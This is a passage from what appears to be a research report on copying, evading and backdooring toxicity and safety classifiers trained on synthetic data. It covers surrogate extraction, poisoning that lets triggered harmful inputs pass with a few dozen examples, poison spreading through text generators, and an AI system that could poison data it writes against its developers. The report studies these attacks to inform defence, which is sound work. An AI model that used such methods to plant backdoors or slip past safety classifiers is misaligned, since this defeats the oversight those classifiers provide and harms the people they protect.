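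The study also targeted a whole chatbot rather than a classifier alone. ChatGPT may refuse a request because of its own training, a separate classifier, or both, and the attacker sees only the final answer. The surrogate also learned from ChatGPT's judgments of other answers, which may not match the decisions of any classifier around it. The study therefore shows that someone can cheaply train a model to imitate some of a chatbot's caution, but not that they can copy the classifier that guards it. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether attacks prepared on the surrogate worked on the chatbot, so they give no transfer rate.

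### Whether synthetic training data makes copying easier

When a developer generates the training data, an outsider may be able to produce something similar. The attacker's task is easiest when the dataset is public, as ToxiGen is. If a company fine-tuned an open model on ToxiGen alone and the attacker knew this, the attacker could repeat the fine-tuning and get a surrogate without querying the company's classifier. The two classifiers would share their data and base model but differ somewhat because of random choices during training. An attacker could do the same with a public collection of human-written posts, because the advantage comes from the data being public.

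Even if a synthetic training set is private, an outsider with the same generator and similar instructions might produce queries close to it, which isn't possible with a private collection of forum posts.

An attacker who has the same instructions may also need the same generator. Changing the generator made a large difference to ToxiCraft's results, so the wrong one might produce a rather different dataset.

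The hate-speech experiments used machine-written queries, but TweetHate, and probably Perspective, had been trained on human-written posts. The high agreement shows that an attacker can copy such detectors with synthetic queries, at least for labelling more synthetic text. The experiments don't test whether a detector trained on synthetic text would be easier to copy.

If generator-matched queries raised agreement by two percentage points, transfer might rise considerably. In the original study, the two surrogates with the highest agreement (0.955) had transfer rates of 0.471 and 0.496, while the two with the lowest (0.933) had rates of 0.208 and 0.254. But this evidence comes from only six surrogates of three different detectors, and the pattern was much weaker on the newly written texts in the replication.

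Synthetic data could also make agreement easier to achieve without helping evasion. If a generator's harmful and harmless texts differ sharply, a surrogate can learn to separate them from few examples. The target will then score most of these texts near 0 or 1, so the attacker learns little about the region near the threshold, where reworded texts end up. An attacker who used only generator-like queries might get a surrogate with excellent agreement but poor transfer. This is a plausible guess, but no published experiment seems to have tested it on toxicity classifiers.

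### Detecting synthetic training data from outside

An attacker who wants to exploit synthetic training data would first need to know that the target had used it. Wu, Yang and colleagues showed that outsiders can often tell from a classifier's scores (*Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, 2025). They intended the method for regulators, customers and the companies whose language models generated the data, but an attacker could use it too.

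The method relies on confidence. Generated text has regular features of vocabulary, structure and meaning, and a classifier trained on it learns to use them. When it sees new generated text, it tends to be more confident than a classifier trained only on human text. The auditor sends n generated texts xᵢ with known labels yᵢ and calculates the average score that the classifier C gives to the correct label:

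average confidence = (1/n) · Σᵢ C(xᵢ) for label yᵢ

If the average is above a cut-off, the auditor concludes that the training data included synthetic text. To set the cut-off, the auditor trains 10 reference classifiers on human text and 10 on data that includes synthetic text, then picks the value that best separates the two groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, assigning news articles to topics and detecting spam. Four language models generated the synthetic data. In each test, half of the audited classifiers were trained only on human text, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The others were trained on purely synthetic data, on mixtures with 10% to 100% synthetic text, or on mixtures of text from all four generators.

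With 200 synthetic queries, the auditor was right 86.8% of the time on average. With human-written queries, it was right 93.2% of the time on classifiers trained entirely on synthetic data, but only 67.5% of the time when the share of synthetic text varied. With full access to the model's internals, its average accuracy was 94.4%. Training the 20 reference classifiers cost less than $2 per task.

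For spam detectors trained on data with different shares of GPT-3.5 text, accuracy rose from 62.4% with 10 queries to 92.4% with 200. Even 200 queries are far fewer than the thousands used to copy the hate-speech detectors, so an operator would be unlikely to notice them.

This is the best available evidence that a classifier's answers reveal something about the synthetic origin of its training data. It has three limits as evidence about toxicity classifiers.

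- None of the three tasks involved harmful text. Language models often refuse to write abuse or tone it down, so an auditor might find it harder to produce queries that resemble the training data.
- All of the audited classifiers came from the small models BERT and DistilBERT, and the researchers deliberately excluded large language models. Several classifiers trained on synthetic data, such as the one in Anthropic's backdoor study, are large language models.
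- The audit gives a yes-or-no answer about synthetic data and doesn't identify the generator. In the main experiments, the auditor used the same generators as the developer, although Wu and colleagues report that the method still works well with different ones.

The audit's errors would also matter more outside the laboratory. Suppose only 20% of the classifiers in use were trained on synthetic data, and the auditor was right 87% of the time both for those classifiers and for the rest. Out of 1,000 classifiers, the auditor would correctly flag 174 as trained on synthetic data and wrongly flag 104 others, so more than a third of the positive results would be false.

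Wu and colleagues measured whether an outsider can detect synthetic training data, but they did not copy the classifiers. It remains an inference that an attacker could generate similar text and use it to build a surrogate that is better for evasion.

### Defences and what they cost

Zhao and colleagues write that companies selling predictions can defend themselves by monitoring queries, altering outputs and limiting access, but that they must trade off protection against the quality of the service. The published experiments allow some rough estimates of this trade-off for toxicity classifiers.

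At 60 requests a minute, the limit of Perspective's free tier, an attacker could collect answers to 5,800 texts in about 97 minutes. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would increase this to six days, or less if the attacker had several accounts, but it would also make the service unusable for a forum with 10,000 messages a day.

Rate limits also make a surrogate more attractive. Becker and colleagues needed more than five minutes per text to attack Perspective directly, but only about four seconds to attack the RoBERTa surrogate. The limit slows every direct attack, but it slows an attacker who uses a surrogate only while they collect the answers to train it.

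Limits work better where an attacker can reach the classifier only by posting. Few honest users write thousands of posts a day, so a platform can set a low limit without inconveniencing many people. Moderators and other users can also see the attacker's queries.

Returning labels without confidence scores makes extraction less efficient and blocks the usual word-by-word attacks. The audit by Wu and colleagues gives an idea of how much less labels reveal. With 200 synthetic queries, it was right 87.0% of the time using confidence scores and 76.5% using only the accuracy of the labels, averaged over the purely synthetic and single-generator mixed cases.

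An attacker can still copy a classifier that returns only labels, and the copy then gives the attacker the scores that the original withholds. Hiding scores may therefore stop direct attacks but make copying more worthwhile. No published study seems to have compared copies trained on scores with copies trained on labels for the same toxicity classifier.

Customers who receive only labels can't choose their own threshold or send the highest-scoring posts to moderators first. A service could instead round its scores or add a little noise to them. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 preserves most of the ranking but gives the attacker more information than a label would. Noise changes decisions about posts near the threshold, so some harmless posts are flagged and some harmful ones pass.

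Shen and colleagues expect attackers to send large numbers of similar requests while collecting answers, so they recommend that operators look for extraction at that stage. The queries in their own experiment would be harder to spot than the near-identical queries of a direct attack, because they were about 34 identity groups and came from six language models.

The share of hateful text is a better sign of copying. Half of the queries were hateful, while an ordinary forum might have 2%. An attacker could add harmless texts to hide this, but getting down to 2% would take about 145,000 queries in total, or 40 hours at 60 requests a minute. Monitoring and rate limits are therefore more effective together than separately.

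However, honest customers also send unusual traffic. A forum may submit only the posts that its users have reported, and researchers test detectors on datasets in which half the examples are hateful. A service that blocked such accounts would lose customers and make independent testing harder. Yao and colleagues suggest withholding or obscuring answers to anomalous queries, which has the same drawback. They did not test any of the countermeasures they propose.

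A surrogate copies the classifier as it was when the attacker collected its answers. If the developer later retrains the classifier, some attacks prepared on the surrogate should stop working. Synthetic data makes it easier to retrain often.

Retraining may not remove the weaknesses that the attacker found, because a new version with the same base model, generator and constitution may make many of the same mistakes. Becker and colleagues trained new surrogates of omni-Moderation rather than testing copies of the old model on it, so their results don't show how quickly a surrogate becomes outdated. A developer could measure this by preparing attacks on a copy of one version and running them on the next.

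Frequent changes to the classifier also burden customers, who have to recheck their thresholds after each update because the same threshold can produce more false alarms. Researchers who use the scores to compare posts from different years can't tell whether people's behaviour or the classifier has changed.

**Keeping the pipeline secret.** The results for TweetHate suggest that a developer could reduce transfer by not revealing the base model. Concealing the generator and the constitution might also make it harder to produce similar queries. But if the constitution is secret, outsiders can't check whether its rules are fair or complete. The law may not allow full secrecy either. Wu and colleagues cite California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training datasets, including their use of synthetic data.

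## Backdoors planted in the fine-tuning data

Someone who can alter the training data can add a mistake they choose, whereas evasion and extraction both depend on mistakes the classifier already makes. In several recent experiments, a few dozen altered examples were enough to add one.

### How a classifier learns the trigger

The poisoned examples are harmful texts that contain the trigger and are labelled "harmless". The training set also contains thousands of harmful texts without the trigger, labelled "harmful". The classifier can fit both the poisoned and the clean examples by learning to flag harmful text unless the trigger is present.

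The simple classifier from the discussion of extraction, which adds up a weight for each word, shows why a small number can be enough. Let h be the log-odds that a text gets from its ordinary words, and let t be 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The trigger has its own weight w, which starts at zero:

log-odds of the score = h + w · t

Each training example then changes w by

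change in w = −η · (s − y) · t

Here s is the classifier's score, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. For a clean example t is 0, so only the poisoned examples change w, and each of them lowers it.

Suppose a harmful text scores 0.95, which is about 3 in log-odds, and the threshold is 0.50 (the figures are invented). Adding the trigger will get the text past the classifier once the trigger's weight, w, has fallen to −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first poisoned example lowers w by 0.095. Each later example lowers it by less because the score is falling, so reaching −3 takes about 40 poisoned examples. That number is the same whether the training set contains 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

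The calculation leaves out the other weights. Each poisoned example also teaches the classifier that the harmful words around the trigger are harmless, and the clean harmful examples have to undo this. The clean data therefore helps hide the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, found that benign examples kept the bad behaviour confined to inputs with the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

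Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) sometimes got no backdoor when they fine-tuned models on a small set of poisoned examples alone, but got a reliable one when they mixed the same examples with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains the trigger, either the trigger or something else the examples share could explain the labels. Clean examples share the task and format but lack the trigger, which rules out the other explanations.

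Clean examples counteract the backdoor only if they contain the trigger. A harmful text that contains it and is correctly labeled would push w back up. The rarer the trigger is in ordinary text, the less often this happens.

### Two conditions for success

A backdoor has to work when the trigger is present and leave the classifier's ordinary behaviour intact. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) measures the first by the attack success rate on texts with the trigger, and the second by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary texts that the model still classifies correctly.

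Clean accuracy can barely change even when a toxicity classifier misses many more harmful messages. In the earlier example with 200 harmful messages among 10,000, missing 50 more of them would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point. The number of harmful texts without the trigger that the classifier still flags, at an unchanged false positive rate, is a more informative measure.

As with evasion, the attack success rate needs a baseline. For a backdoor, the baseline is the share of harmful texts containing the trigger that an unpoisoned classifier misses, since adding unusual words may lower a text's toxicity score even without poisoning.

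### Early results on toxic text

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested an attack on BERT using a dataset of offensive language. The attacker publishes a tampered version of a general language model, which a developer downloads and fine-tunes on clean data. With the attacker's trigger added, 7.3% of toxic texts passed a classifier built on the original model and 100% passed one built on the tampered model. The F1 score on ordinary text fell only from 80.2 to 79.3. When the attacker did not have the developer's dataset and prepared the model on other toxicity data, between 96.7% and 100% still passed.

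*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) poisoned the fine-tuning data. The researchers used 32,450 online comments, half of them toxic, and made the trigger nearly invisible by replacing a few characters with look-alikes. The classifier passed up to 99.45% of toxic comments with the trigger, while its AUC stayed at about 95%, the same as a clean classifier's. Replacing only one character gave success rates between 69% and 86%, depending on the character's position. In another version, a language model wrote a different trigger sentence for every comment, so there was no fixed phrase to search for.

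Researchers in this period usually described an attack by the share of the data it poisoned. Yan and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in hate-speech classifiers by poisoning 3% or 0.5% of the training texts, and trained until at least 70% of the texts containing the trigger passed. In a set of 33,000 texts, those shares would be 990 and 165 examples. If an attack's success depended on this share, developers could protect themselves by generating more data.

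### A nearly constant number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of poisoned data hardly matters. Their main experiment concerned pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

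The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

The researchers found much the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers build classifiers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of them poisoned to make it answer in German whenever the trigger appeared. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In another experiment, the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again had little effect.

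A formula that they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the effect is. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of n,

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a fixed success rate, this formula implies that β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For 80% success, increasing n from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required number of poisoned examples by about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one only summarizes their results within the range they tested.

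Other training choices matter more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. The simple classifier above shows the same trend, since it takes more steps to move w when each step is smaller.

The order of the examples also affects whether the attack works. The near-constant number of poisoned examples applies when they are spread through the training run, as they would be if a developer shuffled the data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first and 100,000 clean examples after them, the success rate fell almost to zero. A backdoor might therefore fade in a classifier that the developer keeps updating with clean data. If the developer instead retrains from scratch on the same file, each run includes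 the poisoned examples again.

### Anthropic's experiment

Bowers and colleagues tested whether the same holds for a classifier trained on synthetic data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 of the generated biology questions described at the start of this report. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to each set, all with the same trigger phrase. They ran every combination three times, with new poisoned examples each time. They also drew new training data for each run, except for the largest set, which used all the questions they had.

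About 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at every training set size, making up 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest. With that many, nearly all harmful questions containing the trigger passed the classifier, whether they came from the pipeline that produced the training data or from a separate adversarial set.

The number of poisoned examples needed may still have grown slightly with the size of the dataset. If the formula for GPT-3.5 also held here, going from 8,000 training examples to 33,000 would raise that number by about 4%, or one or two examples. Tests at 8, 16 and 32 poisoned examples are too widely spaced to detect such a small increase, or to show whether 20 or 25 would have been enough.

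The researchers repeated the attack on an internal Anthropic classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier passed 67 of 100 harmful test inputs containing the trigger, and with 128 it passed all 100. These results are not evidence that the internal classifier is harder to poison, because the base model, the training data and the mix of examples the researchers added were all different.

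They also trained the internal classifier only once for each number of poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a small classifier that detects prompt injections and trained it three times at each setting. With 22 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. A second run of Anthropic's internal classifier with 32 examples could easily have given a result well above or below 67%. The result for 128 examples is probably more stable, because Lelle's runs varied much less once success was close to 100%.

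### Why the number isn't always 32

The published results agree that the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share, but the number itself varies widely.

| Study | What the trigger does | Size of training set | Poisoned examples that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Produces gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Switches the answer to German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 |
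| Lelle, 1.5 billion parameters | Passes a prompt injection | 546 | 25 |
| Bowers and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Passes a harmful biology question | 8,000 to 33,000 | About 32 |
| Bowers and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 | Passes a harmful input | Not given | Between 32 and 128 |
| *SilentCall*, 4 billion parameters | Makes a hidden tool call | 795 to 3,181 benign examples | About 1,000 |

The most useful comparison for classifiers is between Lelle's experiment and Anthropic's. The two attacks needed a similar number of poisoned examples, even though Anthropic's largest set was 60 times the size of Lelle's. Lelle's attack went from failing to working within a narrow range. Almost nothing passed with 10 poisoned examples, about 31% passed with 15, and about 94% with 24. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout.

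Larger models may be easier to poison. When Lelle repeated the attack on a model with seven billion parameters, it succeeded 58% of the time with five poisoned examples, a number that had no effect on the smaller model. The attack worked reliably on the larger model with only 15.

*SilentCall* needed far more poisoned examples. In 161 training runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, even where they made up almost half the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000. The behaviour was more complicated than in the other experiments, because the model had to learn to carry out an additional action in the right form, while a backdoored classifier only has to replace one label with the other. That probably explains much of the difference, though the studies also used different models and training settings.

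The share of poisoned examples mattered in at least one study. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) measured how often a poisoned model mentioned a particular subject, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. These attacks used much larger shares of poison than the attacks on classifiers. They are a reason not to treat the near-constant number as a law, but they cast little doubt on the results for a few dozen examples with a distinctive trigger.

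### Damage to the rest of the classifier

Backdoors often made Anthropic's classifier less robust. Bowers and colleagues tested poisoned and clean classifiers on harmful questions without the trigger. The poisoned classifiers missed about as many plainly worded questions as the clean ones, but they missed more when the researchers embedded the questions in text meant to persuade the classifier not to flag them.

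A likely reason is that the classifier learned a broader rule than the attacker intended. Thirty-two examples with the same phrase don't show which part of the phrase matters, and text with a similar meaning may set off the same response. Souly and colleagues test for this by measuring how often a model still behaves normally on inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger. This near-trigger accuracy stayed high in their fine-tuning experiments.

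Lelle found that how broad a rule the classifier learned depended on the trigger. With one trigger, the classifier in effect learned a single rare word. It passed 96% of malicious prompts containing any phrase with that word, but only 17% of those containing similarly structured phrases without it. With another trigger, made of common words, the classifier learned a combination of several words and ignored most other phrases. This trigger's average success rate after 25 poisoned examples was 79%, compared with 100% for the first.

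In some of Anthropic's experiments, including those on the internal classifier, the loss of robustness was so small that the researchers think red-teamers would probably not have noticed it. They didn't test this prediction with red-teamers, and measured robustness with fixed sets of questions instead. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that a person who finds that one wording almost works will try variations, and might discover a weakness that a fixed set misses.

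They also used only one kind of trigger, a phrase that seems to give the classifier a reason not to flag the text. A language model may learn to respond to such a phrase from fewer examples than it would need for a meaningless string. The phrase also resembles some of the text that people use to get past classifiers, which would explain why the damage appeared on that kind of text. A meaningless trigger might therefore do less damage. Lelle's two triggers show that the choice of trigger can change both the success rate and the breadth of the rule, so the figure of 32 and the pattern of lost robustness may not hold for other triggers.

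### Outsiders, insiders and synthetic data

Anthropic's experiment shows that synthetic training data does not prevent backdoors. It can't show whether synthetic data makes them easier or harder to plant, because the researchers did not also poison a classifier trained on human-written text.

Results from other studies can't show whether the origin of the text affects how many examples a backdoor needs. The fine-tuning experiments in the table needed from 25 to 90 examples for fairly simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues got nearly the same range by changing only the learning rate. Differences of this size could come from the learning rate, the model or the trigger as easily as from the origin of the text.

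Whether people or a language model wrote the training data probably makes little direct difference to a backdoor. How well a classifier learns a trigger depends on whether clean examples contain it, and a sufficiently rare trigger will be absent from both forum posts and generated text. The origin of the data could still have an indirect effect, because generated examples tend to share a format. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples in the same format as the poisoned ones can help a model pick out the trigger. An attacker might therefore need slightly less poison for a uniform synthetic dataset than for a varied collection of posts. Nobody appears to have tested this on toxicity classifiers.

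Synthetic data more clearly limits who can plant poisoned examples, because outsiders can't post text into a dataset that a model writes from a constitution. This protection is more valuable because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays about the same as a dataset grows. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets collected from the web therefore give outsiders more places to insert text without requiring many more examples.

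Outsiders still have some ways to plant backdoors in the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues attacked Rapid Response and got up to 96% of harmful inputs past the poisoned classifier. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the base model, and generating the fine-tuning data does not prevent this. Developers who fine-tune an open model depend on whoever published it. Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor deliberately planted in a model can remain after fine-tuning on clean data. It's less clear that an outsider could create a lasting backdoor by planting documents on the web, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining largely disappeared after further training designed to correct the behaviour. Bowers and colleagues did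 not test poisoning of the base model.

Insiders can have access to the training data whether or not it is synthetic. An employee who can edit the finished training file can add 32 examples to a set of generated questions as easily as to a set of forum posts. An AI system working against its developers might not need additional permissions, because a synthetic pipeline already uses a language model to write the examples.

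Because the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, generating more data doesn't make the insider's task much harder. A larger synthetic dataset may still improve the classifier in other ways, but on this evidence it won't dilute the poisoned examples enough to protect the classifier.

To isolate the effect of synthetic data, researchers could poison a human-written and a synthetic dataset of the same size with the same trigger, then fine-tune the same base model on each with identical settings. They would need to test many numbers of poisoned examples between 8 and 32, where single runs vary most, and repeat the run several times at each number. If the backdoor worked equally well in both datasets at every number, the only remaining difference between them would be how much access an attacker has to the data.

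## Whether poison passes through the text generator

Developers often generate training data with a language model that someone else trained. An attacker who has poisoned that model doesn't need access to the classifier's dataset. But the attack works only if the generator's output carries the poison and the classifier learns the attacker's rule from it. The experiments below mostly used chat models, and none trained a toxicity classifier on a poisoned generator's text, so the conclusions about classifiers are partly inference.

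### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Liang and colleagues studied a scenario in which one developer trains a language model on poisoned data. A second developer, who doesn't know about the poison, sends the model a large set of queries and trains a new model on the answers. The queries come from public datasets, real users or hired writers, so the attacker doesn't control them.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some attacks changed what the model said about a topic, for instance by making it disparage a politician or misstate a mathematical constant. Others were backdoors that made the model refuse requests, answer negatively or comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The researchers then queried each poisoned model with other examples from the same datasets and measured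 the infection rate, the share of generated text that contained the attacker's content.

The table shows the results for five established backdoor methods. Each range covers the three behaviours.

| Backdoor method | Attack success rate on the generator | Infection rate of its output |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 85.9–100% | 0.02–0.15% |
| CTBA | 89.9–100% | 0.12–0.45% |
| MTBA | 85.9–96.5% | 0.05–0.30% |
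| Sleeper Agent | 24.5–84.9% | 0.00% |
| VPI | 85.9–98.5% | 0.00–0.02% |

Liang and colleagues summarise the infection rate of ordinary attacks as below 0.1%. Six of these fifteen results are higher, but all are far below the 2% in the generator's training data.

This is because hardly any queries activate the poison. The researchers counted how many of more than 4.3 million queries from three public datasets touched on a poisoned topic. The share was 0.00%, 0.09%, 0.23% and 0.24% in the four combinations of topic and dataset that they report.

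This can be written as a formula. Let q be the share of queries that touch the poisoned topic or contain the trigger, and let a be the generator's attack success rate on those queries. Let b be the rate at which the poison appears in answers to all other queries. Then

infected share = q · a + (1 − q) · b

If b is close to zero, the infected share is roughly q · a. With q = 0.24% and a = 100%, 10,000 queries produce 24 infected answers. Adding more poison to the generator's training data can't raise this number, because a can't exceed 100% and the attacker doesn't control q. Liang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for an attacker who poisons as much as 40% of that data.

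The researchers' own results show that b isn't always negligible. In the dataset of reasoning problems, the share of relevant queries rounded to 0.00%, so q · a would be close to zero. Yet when they inserted the false value of the constant as plain text, 1.10% of the generated answers contained it. Most of those answers must have been to queries counted as unrelated.

Ordinary poison also became less effective over a series of five models, each trained on text from the one before, with the attack success rate dropping sharply after the first. The researchers also designed a modified attack that makes the generator produce the poison in answers to unrelated queries, which raises b. This attack increased the infection rate for backdoors to between 22% and 79%.

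### A small share can be a large number

The success of a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. At an infection rate of 0.1%, a synthetic dataset of 33,000 examples would contain 33 infected ones, about as many as Bowers and colleagues needed when they poisoned their classifier's data directly. A dataset the size of HaloGuard's, with about 1.26 million records, would contain roughly 1,260.

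Generating more data from a poisoned model produces more infected examples, whereas an insider who alters 32 examples infects only those 32, however large the file is.

These figures are an upper limit on the danger because they count every infected example as working poison. That is often wrong for a classifier, for reasons that depend on the labels.

### Narrow queries activate more of the poison

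The low values of q come from general-purpose datasets, whose questions cover many subjects. A pipeline for a toxicity classifier repeatedly prompts its generator about a short list of harms. If the attacker has poisoned one of those subjects, q could be much higher.

ToxiGen's statements cover 13 minority groups and PersonaHate's cover 34. If the queries are divided equally among the groups, poison concerning one group would be relevant to about 7.7% of the queries in a pipeline like ToxiGen's and 2.9% in one like PersonaHate's. Poison that affected every request for harmful text would be relevant to about half the queries used to generate a balanced dataset.

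The next table applies the formula to a dataset of 33,000 examples, with a = 90% and b = 0. The share in the top row is a measurement, and the others are assumptions based on how the datasets are organised. No one has measured the infection rate of such a pipeline in these experiments.

| What the poison concerns | Relevant share of queries | Infected share | Infected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
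| A topic in general-purpose queries | 0.24% | 0.22% | About 70 |
| One of 34 groups | 2.9% | 2.6% | About 870 |
| One of 13 groups | 7.7% | 6.9% | About 2,280 |
| All harmful text | 50% | 45% | About 14,850 |

Switching from general queries to a list of 13 groups produces 32 times as many infected examples. The reassuring result from general-purpose data therefore doesn't apply to toxicity pipelines when a subject triggers the poison.

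When a rare string activates the poison, a developer's generation prompts will almost never trigger it (q stays close to zero), however narrow their subject is. A developer who builds prompts from a constitution has no reason to include a meaningless string that an attacker chose. The exception is a pipeline that uses outside text as seeds, as Rapid Response does, because an attacker could put the string into that text.

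*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence for the effect of narrow queries. It studies distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers. The attacker adds 25 poisoned examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data, making up 0.25% of it, and targets a single task that the student will later learn from the teacher. When the task was summarising product reviews, the poisoned models inserted an advertisement for a particular shop into the summaries.

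On the targeted task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%, so the poison passed to the student in full. Every query for that task is relevant to the poison, so q is 1 within the task and the infected share should be about equal to the teacher's rate of biased answers. The same poison would appear in almost none of the answers to general queries.

Chaudhari and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by assuming it could obtain sample queries from the targeted task, though not the ones the developer would use. An outsider might produce reasonable imitations of such queries for a toxicity classifier with a published constitution. The attacker also had to get examples into the teacher's training data, for instance through outside contractors.

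The tasks all required the student to write text or code, so it could reproduce the advertisement as it had seen it. A classifier outputs a label, so the content that the generator adds is useful to an attacker only if it makes the classifier give the wrong label.

### Why infected text may not create a backdoor

Many pipelines label each text according to the request that produced it, regardless of what the text contains. A generator that adds a trigger to its text can therefore affect the classifier differently depending on which requests prompt it to do so.

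The table below shows the difference for the simple classifier used earlier to explain backdoors. It lists the change in the trigger's weight after a single example, assuming a learning rate of 0.1 and a classifier that already scores harmful text at 0.95 and harmless text at 0.05 (the figures are invented).

| Text that contains the trigger | Label | Change in the trigger's weight |
|---|---|---|
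| Harmful | Harmless | −0.095 |
| Harmless | Harmless | −0.005 |
| Harmful | Harmful | +0.005 |

A generator that adds the trigger to everything it writes produces equal numbers of the examples described in the last two rows, and their effects cancel out. Even an infection rate of 60% would then leave no backdoor. If the generator adds the trigger only to harmless text, the classifier gradually learns to associate the trigger with harmless text, but each example has only a nineteenth of the effect of a mislabelled harmful one. The difference is smaller early in training, when the classifier can't yet tell harmful text from harmless text.

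For the strongest effect, the generator must write harmful text containing the trigger when the developer has asked for harmless text. This is more complicated than the behaviours in most published backdoor experiments, because the generator has to recognise what kind of example the developer wants and then produce the opposite. In *SilentCall*, models needed about 1,000 poisoned examples to learn a hidden tool call, which suggests that an attacker might need far more poisoned examples to teach a generator this behaviour than to teach a classifier to ignore a phrase.

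Generators sometimes produce mislabelled examples even without an attacker. In ToxiGen's human check, readers disagreed with the label on about 5% of the ordinarily sampled "benign" statements. A poisoned generator that added a trigger mainly to those statements would supply the mislabelled examples the attack requires, though these experiments don't show how an attacker could make it pick them out.

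### Whether a student inherits a trigger it has never seen

A classifier might also inherit the generator's backdoor from text that doesn't contain the trigger. The evidence from distillation is mostly against this. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models did not transfer effectively to student models, even though the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as its text. If backdoors rarely transfer when the student has those probabilities, they are unlikely to transfer through text alone.

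An attacker can design a backdoor to survive distillation. In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) optimised triggers by imitating distillation, and the backdoor then reached small student models trained on clean data. However, Chaudhari and colleagues note that this method assumes control over the teacher's entire training. It would better suit an attacker who publishes a poisoned model for others to download than one who can only add some examples to a company's data.

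The results change when the student's data contains the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from three families of chat models to refuse any request that contained a rare two-letter string. They then trained smaller students from the same families on the teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. To find out what the teacher contributed, they trained other students on the same prompts, with refusals for those 150 and ordinary human-written answers for the rest.

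When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone almost as well as the students with a poisoned teacher did. The smallest student, from the Qwen family, learned it much less well without a teacher, refusing about 10% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 62% when it learned from the teacher's text and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

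The 10% and 62% students were trained on the same 150 poisoned examples. Only the 2,850 clean answers differed, so training on the teacher's clean text made the student learn the poison more readily. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a related model is easier for a student to fit than human writing, which may leave it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor.

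The inherited backdoors were often imprecise. The Qwen student with the 95% rate also refused 44% of requests that ended in some other two-letter string, though its teacher was less selective, refusing 99%. When the researchers placed the trigger at random positions instead, the Gemma students refused 26% of requests with the wrong string, compared with 14% for their teachers. A classifier with such a broad rule would miss harmful text with many kinds of odd additions, which would help other attackers but also make the backdoor easier for red-teamers to notice.

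The trigger appeared in 5% of these students' prompts, a much larger share than ordinary poison makes up in general-purpose data. The students also learned a fixed refusal, whereas a backdoored classifier has to reverse a judgement that thousands of other examples support.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

The poison described so far has been visible in the data as a trigger, a false statement or an advertisement. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a preference through text that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with open models. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than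 numbers in the right format, fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and ask the student for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names the teacher's favourite far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

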